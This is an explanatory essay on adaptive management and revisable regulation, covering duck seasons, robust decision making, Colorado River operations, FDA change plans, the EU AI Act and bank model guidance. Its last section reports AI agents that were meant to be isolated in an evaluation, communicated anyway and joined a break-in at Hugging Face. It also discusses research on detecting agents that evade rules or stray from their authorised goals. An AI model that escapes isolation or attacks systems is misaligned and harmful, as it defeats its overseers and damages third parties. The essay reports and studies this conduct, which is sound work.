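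The same rule ends annual rulemaking. Over the previous eight years, the Service published its final regulations an average of only seven days before the first seasons opened. It will now issue a memorandum every three years, and the first covers 2026–27 to 2028–29, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). Surveys and harvest decisions remain annual, and the Service will revise a memorandum early if the yearly calculation indicates a different season.

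Since 1995, neither the Service nor the Flyway Councils have recommended departing from the general duck season that the rule calculates. That record is impressive, but it has been easy to keep because the rule has kept prescribing the longest season available. The Service did override its separate pintail rule in 2002 and 2003 to be stricter, when pintails reached record lows, and it revised that rule in 2004. Nobody knows whether the states would accept a closed mallard season as readily as they have accepted long ones.

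### Why agencies rarely carry it out in full

Johnson and Pine judge that agencies rarely realise the potential of adaptive management. They say most programmes at best adjust their actions without re-examining their goals, and few redesign the institutions involved. Even the duck programme has not done so, since separate authorities still run harvest and habitat policy despite a 2012 plan to integrate them. Johnson helped develop that programme, so his criticism of it is more persuasive than his praise. Johnson and Pine's overall judgement rests on their experience, as the preprint does not count successes and failures.

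In a typical failure, an agency calls its restoration programme adaptive, but nobody writes down rival hypotheses, monitoring is underfunded, and no rule specifies what will change if results disappoint. Years later the agency has data but has learned nothing from them. Johnson and Pine trace this to incentives more than to poor science. Officials who disclose uncertainty invite criticism for outcomes they only partly control, much as the officials Campbell described feared evidence that a reform had failed. Agencies promote people for caution and compliance, which over time produces leaders badly suited to running experiments. An election, a lawsuit or a news story can also lead new leaders to abandon a decision rule that everyone had agreed on.

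Adaptive management is also harder when authority is divided. On the Missouri River, after decades of litigation, Congress authorised a committee of federal, state, tribal and private representatives to advise on the recovery programme. The committee broadened representation, and an independent scientific review built some trust, but some members worked outside the committee to limit what the programme could do.

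Warmer water and a falling reservoir may let smallmouth bass establish themselves below Glen Canyon Dam and prey on native fish. Johnson and Pine propose that managers state competing hypotheses instead of seeking a single authoritative forecast, choose monitoring that can distinguish between those hypotheses, and specify in advance how their response will change.

In the preprint, Johnson and Pine also blame the lack of a coordinator. Scientists build models, interested groups argue about values and officials decide, but often nobody is assigned to coordinate the process between the plan and its execution. Johnson and Pine want agencies to create a permanent post for a decision analyst with no policy agenda, and to keep a running record of objectives, models, actions, outcomes and the reasons for each change. They also want agencies to reward managers who change course on good evidence.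 Their case for these reforms rests mainly on their own experience, since they don't compare agencies that adopted the reforms with agencies that did not.

Their first proposal is to require a written test before any programme may be called adaptive. The agency must have legal authority over a recurring decision, a limited list of options, and objectives that the main groups can accept. It also needs plausible models, monitoring that can compare predictions with results, and freedom to change its decision later. Duck hunting passes unusually well, with one responsible agency, a decision every year, four possible seasons and some monitoring that dates from 1955. A school district that offers tutoring every year might also pass. A city's decision on whether to build a reservoir would fail because it is made only once. Johnson and Pine also exclude problems so uncertain that nobody can list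 the plausible models.

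## Choosing policies that do not depend on one forecast

A city that builds a reservoir can't revise its decision every year as the duck managers do, and the reservoir may stand for a century. The records of learned models and human forecasters give little reason to trust any single forecast that far ahead. Instead of designing the reservoir for the most likely future climate, the city can look for a policy that would do tolerably well under many forecasts.

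### Testing a policy in many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes robust decision making, a method for finding policies that do not depend on one forecast. It is meant for deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its possible inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. A policy is robust if, judged by the different parties' values, it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures.

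Suppose a water agency must decide how much to release from its reservoir each year. It proposes a policy, such as a generous fixed release. Analysts then simulate that policy in hundreds or even millions of futures, each with a different combination of river flow, demand and assumptions about how the system works, and look for conditions that the failures share. Perhaps the reservoir runs dry mainly when a decade of low flow coincides with growing demand. The agency revises the policy for those conditions, for example by cutting releases whenever the reservoir is less than 40% full, and the analysts test the new version to see where it fails.

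Analysts use the model here to find a policy's weaknesses, so nobody has to predict which future will occur. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, argues that prediction alone fails when it is most needed, with many options, a complex system and no agreed probabilities. But the simulation still has to be roughly right in conditions that may never have occurred. If a learned model is unreliable outside its training data, its results for unfamiliar futures will be unreliable too, however many of them analysts simulate.

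Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global environmental policy over the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed strategy, from "Stay the Course" to "Crash Effort", was robust. They then tried strategies with milestones, looked for the futures in which these did worst, and added a safety valve, which their *Shaping the Future* (2005) describes as a mechanism that ensures emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high. The strategy with the safety valve still did badly in some futures, which they examined as a remaining risk. The demonstration shows how the steps fit together, but RAND experts stood in for the parties to the decision, so it doesn't show that real opponents would have accepted the result.

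### Regret and the value of a forecast

One way to compare policies without probabilities is to calculate regret, the difference between a policy's score in a given future and the best score any policy gets in that future:

regret of policy a in future f = (best score in f) − (score of a in f)

Suppose the water agency is choosing among three policies and considers two futures. The scores are invented and combine the benefits of water deliveries with the harm from running short.

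| Policy | Score, wet future | Score, dry future | Regret, wet | Regret, dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High release | 100 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Low release | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Flexible | 85 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The flexible policy is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest regret is only 15. It loses some points in the wet future because it holds back water after a few dry years that turn out to be temporary, and some in the dry future because it starts cutting late.

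If the agency can estimate the probability p of a wet future, it can compare average scores instead. High release beats the flexible policy when

100p + 20(1 − p) > 85p + 45(1 − p)

which means p must be above 62.5%. Low release is best when p is below about 17%. Between those values the flexible policy has the highest average, so the agency doesn't need a precise probability to choose it.

A trustworthy forecast is still valuable. If the two futures are equally likely, the flexible policy scores 65 on average, while an agency that always knew which future was coming would score 75. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, the agency would average 68.5 by choosing high release after a wet forecast and the flexible policy after a dry one. A forecast that is right 60% of the time would not raise the average, because the flexible policy would be the best choice after either forecast.

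If a wet future really is 80% likely, an agency that chooses the flexible policy gives up 7 points on average. That loss is not worth accepting if the agency can survive a bad outcome and make the same choice again, but it may be worth accepting if one failure would leave a city without water.

Forecasts are most useful over short periods, and agencies can combine them with robust policies. *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations* (Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) considers this for dam operators, who may have only hours or days to decide whether to release water before a storm. A weather forecast is often good enough for that decision, but it is no use for deciding how large the reservoir should be.

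### Pathways, triggers and lead times

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and co-authors described dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning a sequence of decisions. Planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goals. They map which actions could follow each one, and which later options each choice would close off. They also choose triggers, which are observed values at which preparation for the next action must begin.

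A trigger has to allow for lead time, the years needed to design, fund and build the next defence. Suppose a flood barrier can cope with 90 centimetres of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 20 years. If the sea could rise by as much as 1.5 centimetres a year, then

trigger = 90 − 20 × 1.5 = 60 centimetres

If it also takes five years to confirm that the sea has passed a given level, the trigger has to be 52.5 centimetres. Planners therefore still need a forecast of the fastest plausible rise, but that forecast only has to be right for 25 years, not a century.

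The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, applied the same idea to London's tidal defences in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012. Planners assumed about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 but also examined much larger rises. For a moderate rise, the agency could raise the river walls and improve the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that have protected London since the 1980s. For a larger rise, it could build a new barrier downstream. It did not have to choose between these options in 2012, so it committed to the early work, monitored ten indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences, and scheduled a full review every ten years.

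After the first full review, the updated 2023 plan moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. As the sea rises, the Barrier has to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes a failure more likely. With higher walls upstream, operators can leave it open on more tides.

Bringing a deadline forward by 15 years is good evidence that the review affected the plan, but much weaker evidence that London will be ready, since local authorities and landowners still have to pay for and build the walls. The estuary is also an easy case for triggers because the sea rises slowly, tide gauges measure it well, and building walls in London doesn't take a shared resource from anyone upstream.

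### A river divided on the evidence of wet years

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 gave 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year each to an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot. These amounts were based on an estimated average flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year for 1906 to 1921, according to *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the river's main dams.

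A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, which brought the total to 16.5 million. That was still below the sixteen-year average, but those years were unusually wet.

| Period | Average yearly flow, million acre-feet |
|---|---|
| 1906–1921 | about 18 |
| 1906–2024 | 14.6 |
| 1988–2024 | 13.0 |
| 2000–2024 | 12.4 |
| Latest seven years | 10.3 |

The last figure comes from the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), and the three before it come from the Bureau of Reclamation's technical work. The Bureau's press release gives 12.9 for 2000–2024, perhaps because that figure includes water that joins the river further downstream. In its final environmental study (2026), the Bureau reports that 2000 to 2025 was drier than any 26-year period in a reconstruction going back to the year 760.

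The Compact allocated fixed volumes, so its success depended on one estimate of the river's flow. If the negotiators had given each basin half of whatever the river carried, each would have had 6.2 million acre-feet a year since 2000, and no one would have had to forecast the flow or renegotiate the deal.

Guidelines adopted in 2007 added triggers that required Arizona and Nevada to take less water when Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, fell below set levels. The largest cut was only half a million acre-feet. The states agreed to further cuts in 2019, but the reservoirs kept falling. By August 2026, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam, together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) concludes that the 2007 rules were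 not robust enough. Rules with triggers also need to require actions large enough for the problem.

### Four hundred possible rivers

The 2007 guidelines were due to expire in 2026, so the Bureau of Reclamation began a study of what should replace them. Earlier planning had relied on risk percentages, the share of simulated futures with a bad outcome. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 5* (2023) warned that such a percentage depends completely on which futures analysts choose to simulate. In the new study, the Bureau tested how well each option met its goals across many possible flows and which flows made it fail.

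The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the draft study, explains how analysts assembled 400 traces, each a possible sequence of yearly flows over the coming decades.

| Source of the traces | Number used |
|---|---|
| Flows recorded in 1988–2023, replayed from different starting years | 36 |
| Climate-model projections converted to river flow | 64 |
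| Past flows with a drying trend and larger swings added | 100 |
| Flows from a sixteenth-century drought, in random order | 50 of 100 |
| Climate-model flows, with wet and dry spells ordered as in the distant past | 150 of 5,600 |

The analysts chose the last 200 traces to fill gaps. They described every trace with 13 statistics, such as its driest single year and its wettest decade, and an algorithm repeatedly added the trace that differed most from those already chosen. For example, if the chosen traces average 11, 13 and 14 million acre-feet and the candidates average 12, 13.5 and 16, the algorithm adds the trace averaging 16 first.

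This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes unusual futures more common in the set than they would be in a random sample. A reservoir that empties in a quarter of the traces does not necessarily have a 25% chance of emptying. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) likewise describes the set as a way to find conditions that lead to bad results, not as a prediction. *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* (Callihan, 2026) confirms that the final study also tested each option on 400 traces.

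The analysts still chose which futures to include. Before the last selection, they removed 996 traces they considered implausibly wet, and the appendix describes no similar filter for dry ones. That was probably sensible, since they doubted the climate models' highest flows, but it made the set drier. However, their main reference for a drying river may be too wet. Its median flow for 2027 to 2039 is 13.4 million acre-feet a year, 30% above the average of the latest seven years. Those years may have been dry partly by chance, but a reader who relied on the reference alone could underestimate the risk of low flows.

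The number of traces from each source also affects any score that counts successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of the 36 traces from recent records and 40% of the 50 drought traces, which is 61% of the two groups combined. If the analysts had kept all 100 drought traces, the combined figure would have been 53%, although neither the policy nor the river had changed. The Bureau's staff had found the same weakness in risk percentages.

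Choosing by regret has the same problem. Suppose an analyst adds a third, extremely dry future to the earlier table, in which low release scores 45 and the other two policies score 0. The flexible policy's largest regret rises from 15 to 45, so low release, whose largest regret is 40, now has the smallest maximum regret. The recommended policy has changed because one analyst included that future, without anyone discussing how likely it is.

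Analysts can make better use of the 400 traces by looking for the conditions that cause a policy to fail. If a policy fails whenever flow averages less than 11 million acre-feet for ten years, adding more drought traces doesn't change that finding. People who disagree about the climate can then argue about how likely such a decade is.

### The decision of August 2026

The study compared rules that responded to drought in very different ways. One would release from Lake Powell 65% of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. At the recent average of 10.3 million acre-feet, the release would be 6.7 million, compared with the usual objective of 8.23 million. Another would start cuts to the Lower Basin at 1.3 million acre-feet when the two lakes together were 60% full and increase them steadily to 3.0 million at 30% full. Neither rule requires a forecast of the river's flow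 over the coming decades.

A search for a robust policy can show that none of the options is robust. No reservoir operating rule worked in every future considered. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) warns that even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures.

The Bureau had intended to adopt guidelines that would last about 20 years, but the seven states could not agree on any. On 21 August 2026, the Department of the Interior instead adopted a framework that runs to 2036. The Department expects to issue new operating guidelines about every two years, within fixed limits. Yearly releases from Lake Powell can range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and cuts to Arizona, California and Nevada can total up to 3 million acre-feet, or 40% of their normal supply. The Department deliberately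 left the size of each cut, and each state's share of it, to the later guidelines.

The framework also has triggers, but they start consultations. For example, if the Bureau projects that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet above sea level, officials must consult on further action. Once the lake is ten feet below that threshold, water can leave only through the dam's outlet works, which engineers hesitate to rely on for long periods. If the lake is falling quickly, officials have little time to negotiate before it reaches that level.

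The first guidelines, for 2027 and 2028, cut the three states' supply by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. Greenberg Traurig's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* gives the shares:

| State | Supply in 2027 and 2028, million acre-feet a year | Reduction from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.04 | 27.1% |
| California | 3.96 | 10% |
| Nevada | 0.25 | 16.7% |

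These cuts are smaller than they look, because they are measured from a normal supply of 7.5 million acre-feet and the Lower Basin used an average of only 6.5 million in 2020–24. *The Colorado River water supply crisis in a few graphs, part 2* (Schmidt, Castle and colleagues, 2026) finds that the savings of the last four years are already similar to the initial targets. But the guidelines also require the three states to conserve and store at least another 700,000 acre-feet.

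Nevada sued three days after the decision. It argues that the Department misread the laws governing the river, considered too narrow a range of alternatives and did not properly assess the environmental effects. A Land Desk article posted with Flessa's *The #ColoradoRiver Compact is a dead parrot* (2026) reports that southern Nevada could lose as much as 71% of its allotment, presumably if the Department later makes much larger cuts. Arizona has since joined the suit. When the final study appeared, California's commissioner, JB Hamby, called it an important milestone that did not conclude the states' negotiations (*Statement from JB Hamby on the Post-2026 Final Environmental Impact Statement*, 2026).

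### Flexibility and the postponed allocation

The two-year cycle is defensible because, after the driest winter on record, a 20-year rule might have been wrong within months, and the states can still put an agreement into the next set of guidelines. Berggren (2026), writing in *The #ColoradoRiver is on a knife's edge* for a conservation group that had hoped for a long-term agreement, still accepts that the framework leaves room for collaboration.

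But flexibility can be a way to avoid a decision. Clark Hill's *Colorado River Operations After 2026*, a law firm's guide for water users, points out that the framework defers the hardest disputes over shares to recurring decisions. A farmer considering a more efficient irrigation system now has to guess the outcome of a negotiation as well as the weather. Every new set of guidelines could also bring another lawsuit. The same risk exists when a law includes a review clause but no rule for what happens if the parties can't agree.

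The Colorado River Research Group, an independent group of scholars, was much harsher in December 2026. Its chair, Doug Kenney, wrote in the preface that the system of governance had collapsed and that judges' decisions were replacing bargaining between the states. He called the flawed arithmetic of the legal shares inescapable and did not expect a few wet storms to solve the problem, though he still sees hope in reforming governance and using the dams differently. The members write their chapters separately, so his criticism isn't a joint verdict on the framework.

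His criticism applies more to the institutions than to the 400 traces. Better simulations could have shown more precisely when the reservoirs would fail, but the states mainly disagreed about who should take less water. Lempert and colleagues count disagreement about values as part of deep uncertainty. A robust policy can make such a disagreement easier to resolve if it leaves every party reasonably well off, but no policy can give everyone their full share when the river carries several million acre-feet less than the law allocates.

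The Department could have kept the two-year reviews and still adopted a default schedule to apply whenever the states failed to agree. The schedule would have fixed the total cut and each state's share of it for every reservoir level. Nevada might have sued over that as well. But Las Vegas would have known how much water it stood to lose at each level of Lake Mead, and could have started looking for other supplies before the lake fell that far.

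## Regulation with revision built in

A rule may stay in force long after the conditions it was written for have changed. One answer is planned adaptation, the term McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* for programmes that revise their rules when relevant new knowledge appears and also work to produce that knowledge. If a law orders a review in five years but nobody collects data, the reviewers will know little more than the legislators did. An agency that collects data can still ignore what it finds if it has no duty to revise the rule.

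McCray and colleagues surveyed American environmental, health and safety programmes and found only five with revision built in. Aircraft safety is one of the fields they name. One agency investigates crashes and recommends changes, and another decides whether to change the rules, so the investigators don't have to defend rules of their own.

### Four ways to arrange a revision

Legislators and regulators can prepare for a revision in several ways, which differ in who collects the evidence, who decides, and what happens if nobody acts.

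| Design | Who monitors | What prompts a change | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | usually the agency in charge | a date | the agency or the legislature | the rule stays |
| Sunset clause | usually a legislative committee | an expiry date | the legislature | the rule lapses |
| Regulatory sandbox | the firm and the regulator | the results of a small trial | the regulator | the ordinary rules stay |
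| Experimentalist governance | local bodies, which report their results | a comparison of those results | local and central bodies together | the existing goals stay |

A sunset clause forces legislators to vote on renewing a law, but not to evaluate how it has worked. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent. The renewals alone don't show whether those fourteen had worked well.

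In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries a new product on a limited number of customers under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Innovation Growth Lab describes the purpose as testing new ideas in environments that limit the harm they can do. A small trial can reveal that customers misunderstand a product, but it can't show how a lending model will behave in a recession unless one occurs during the trial.

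Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed experimentalist governance in their work on the European Union. Central and local bodies agree on a broad goal and a way to measure progress. Local bodies choose their own methods, report their results and explain them to their peers, and everyone then revises the goals and methods. The EU's water law of 2000 works roughly like this, with national authorities updating a plan for each river basin every six years. Differences between places provide evidence that a single national rule can't. But a method that works in one place may not work in another, as with class sizes in Tennessee and California.

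### Approving a model's changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes medical software in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for a learned model that needs refitting as patients and treatments change. Since 2022 the law has let the FDA approve planned changes together with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

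Under the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer states what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or an observed drift. It sets pass marks in advance and keeps the test cases away from the people developing the update. It then compares the new version with both the original device and the latest one. The comparison with the original guards against small losses adding up. If each update were compared only with the version before it and could be one percentage point worse, a device that detected 86% of cases could fall to 81% after five updates without failing a test.

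Changes have to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA will consider plans that allow software to update itself, or that give different hospitals different versions. A local version may suit a hospital's patients better, but the hospital will have fewer cases to test it on. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can seek to seize the altered device or stop its sale.

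Most manufacturers don't yet have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, 15 of them in radiology. At least one manufacturer has used its plan, to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to reach the same pass marks as the original, on patients who were not in the training data. The manufacturer also had to check that it did no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. This shows that the procedure can work, but not how quickly a manufacturer could repair a device that had begun to fail.

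### One model from threshold to restoration

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that alerts nurses to sepsis. In tests before sale it detected 86% of cases. Every quarter the manufacturer checks 100 confirmed cases from its customers' hospitals, and it will suspend the software if it detected fewer than 78 of them. Any update must detect significantly more than 80% of cases in a new test, meaning that the whole 95% margin of error lies above 80%. (All the numbers here are invented.)

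| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before sale | The FDA authorises the software and the plan for updating it |
| April | Hospitals adopt a treatment that suppresses fever, one of the signs the model uses |
| End of June | The quarterly check finds that the software detected 71 of 100 cases |
| July | The manufacturer suspends the software, and nurses rely on their own checks |
| October | A retrained version detects 332 of 400 new cases, or 83%, and fails |
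| December | After correcting a fault in the test data, the manufacturer tests it on 400 other cases; it detects 348, or 87%, and returns to use |

The suspension threshold is reasonable for a sample of this size. If the software still detected 86% of cases, it would fall below the threshold by chance in only about 1% of quarters. If its true detection rate had dropped to 70%, it would fall below in about 95% of quarters.

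The October version failed because its margin of error ran from about 79% to 87%. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer has to record such a failure and hold back the update, but it may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. In this case, a hospital had sent the wrong times of diagnosis. If manufacturers didn't have to find such a cause before testing again, they could retest a poor update until it passed by luck.

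Suspending the model may still have been a mistake. If nurses without alerts detect 60 cases in 100, they would do better with software that detects 71, unless they had come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe. The manufacturer should therefore base the threshold on measurements of what happens without the model, as well as on how far performance has fallen since the original test.

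The manufacturer in this example set the suspension rule itself. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make planned changes, and *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft FDA guidance from 2025 also discusses plans for detecting data drift after sale. European law will go further by requiring some users to suspend use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its main monitoring duties on "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, many medical devices, and some uses in schools and courts. The provider, usually the developer, must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, must monitor it too. If they have reason to think it is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A substantial change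 requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA treats changes specified in advance in a similar way.

The Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its future inputs. Developers of systems that continue to learn after sale must remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The rule less clearly covers a lender that refits its model once a year, even though its new data will come only from people the old model approved.

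These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices.

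A system already on the market before the relevant date is mostly exempt until someone significantly changes its design, though systems for public authorities must eventually comply. This exemption gives providers a reason to leave ageing models alone, when a law on monitoring and updating should encourage the opposite.

### Guidance for American banks

American bank supervisors had guidance on managing models long before either of these regimes, and they loosened it in 2026. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (Orrick, 2026).

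The agencies still recommend that a bank compare a model's predictions with outcomes, watch for changes in its customers and markets, and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model whose errors exceed the bank's own thresholds. They also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. That could be valuable in a sudden recession, when the validated model may no longer work.

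The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new guidance leaves the timing to the bank. The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

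A bank that chooses its own thresholds can set them too high. Suppose the lender from earlier sections reviews its model only if more than 12% of approved borrowers default. In the recession, high earners default at 10%, which is above the lender's 8% limit for approving a loan, but the review never starts. Supervisors could object if the losses threatened the bank's safety, but by then it would have made many more of these loans.

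The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The reason is understandable, but a bank might most need a procedure for noticing change when it uses these systems. KPMG reports that the agencies planned to ask for information on such models.

### Whether promised reviews happen

A legal deadline doesn't ensure a timely review. McCray and colleagues also found planned adaptation in air pollution regulation. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after an environmental group had sued over the overdue review. The review requirement was useful mainly because it gave outsiders grounds to sue.

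A rule can also be revised without any evidence of how it works. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they had applied to anyone, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The delay may have been sensible, but it wasn't based on results. The American bank agencies did cite fifteen years of supervisory experience for their revision, along with feedback from the industry, but that is a long time to wait for a correction if the original guidance was wrong.

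The Thames Estuary plan has a better record, since its first full review brought a deadline forward, but the estuary was an easy case. It is much harder to agree on whether a rule about medical software has prevented harm, because nobody sees the accidents that would have happened without it.

### What revision costs

Companies find it harder to invest when the rules may change, but how much harder depends on how the revision process is designed. Under an open-ended review, a manufacturer does not know what will change. An FDA change plan reduces this uncertainty because the manufacturer knows before it starts selling which updates it can make and what tests they must pass.

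Each review is also another opportunity for lobbying. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) drew on a meeting the Chamber held in July with more than fifty leaders from industry, health care and government, including FDA representatives. Manufacturers know things about their products that the FDA needs to hear, and this contact isn't evidence that business has captured the regulator. But a small patients' group probably can't afford to take part in every round of every review, as a large business federation can. Innovation Growth Lab recommends greater transparency to protect against capture and gaming.

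Monitoring takes a lot of work because someone has to look for the cases a model missed. If 2% of inpatients develop sepsis, a hospital group has to examine about 5,000 patients' records to find 100 cases. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 830 hours. Reviewers can save time by starting with patients who received antibiotics, but they may miss patients whose sepsis nobody noticed.

Even a well-designed revision can lag behind the change it responds to. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report, calls this the "pacing problem". The FDA first proposed change plans for learned models in 2019 and issued its final guidance in December 2024. In October 2026, American and British regulators were still working on frameworks for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

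The August 2026 discussion paper doesn't change FDA policy, but it raises the possibility of bringing useful devices to patients sooner. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would protect patients only if monitoring caught problems quickly. In the sepsis example, the software missed extra cases for up to three months before the manufacturer noticed. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may also have to monitor the general-purpose model on which their own product depends.

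### Proposals for adaptive government

Some researchers want governments to use AI to speed up the whole cycle. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) uses an invented case about low-income housing to show how this might work for state and local governments. An AI system compares housing, health and environmental plans, forecasts needs and flood risks, and ranks possible sites. Residents point out that its estimate of housing need overlooks domestic workers. The system finds that school budgets don't account for those workers' children and revises its recommendations. An official makes the decision. The paper also proposes using AI to monitor policies in operation and warn officials about unintended effects.

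No government has tested this scheme as a whole. Its most convincing feature is that residents can correct the system before the decision, since they know things the records omit. Its plan for learning afterwards is weaker. Continuous monitoring could show that rents had risen near the new housing, but not whether the housing caused the rise, and the proposal includes no comparison group or other way to find out. Without one, faster reports might just lead officials to draw false lessons more often.

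Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, proposes simulating AI regulations before adopting them. He objects to fixed risk categories like those in the EU AI Act because companies can reorganise their decisions to stay outside a regulated category. A simulation would include companies that do this, so regulators could look for loopholes. Paz bases the method on his research into why engineering students drop out of university.

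Simulation could expose some loopholes, much as testing a reservoir policy under many possible futures exposes its weak points. But the results depend on assumptions about how companies would respond to rules that don't exist yet. Lucas identified this problem in models of economic policy, and success with student data doesn't solve it. Paz acknowledges that AI regulation is too new, and its data too fragmented, for the kind of analysis that is possible in education.

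### Testing rules on populations of AI agents

A different proposal concerns rules for AI agents that work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated during a security evaluation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues from this case that making each agent safe is not enough, because the rules for how agents interact also affect what they do as a group.

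He proposes testing those rules on matched populations of agents, with the same underlying models, tasks and resources but different rules. In one population, for example, agents that write scientific papers might have to review other papers before they could publish, while in another, reviewing would be voluntary. Researchers would measure whether the first population produced more reliable science. They would separately measure whether the agents kept to their authorised goals, since a rule could improve the work while making the agents harder to control. They would also look for evasion, such as agents trading favourable reviews. Humans would revise the rules based on the results and remain responsible for the goals.

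Törnberg has built one setting where such experiments might take place, a journal for AI researchers called MoltJournal. Software can read the journal's rules, and the journal keeps a record of every version. A public log shows what the agents and editors did. Törnberg reports no experimental results from the journal, and he runs it himself, so independent tests would be especially useful.

In the experiments, researchers could run the same population many times under each rule and compare the outcomes directly, which central banks and school districts can't do. They would still need many populations. Because the agents in a population interact, they don't provide independent evidence, and even a thousand of them count as a single trial of a rule.

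The results might also go out of date quickly. A rule that prevents agents from trading reviews may work because of how one model responds to incentives, and agents built on a newer model may get around it. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment whenever developers replaced the model, before anyone relied on the rule to control the new agents.
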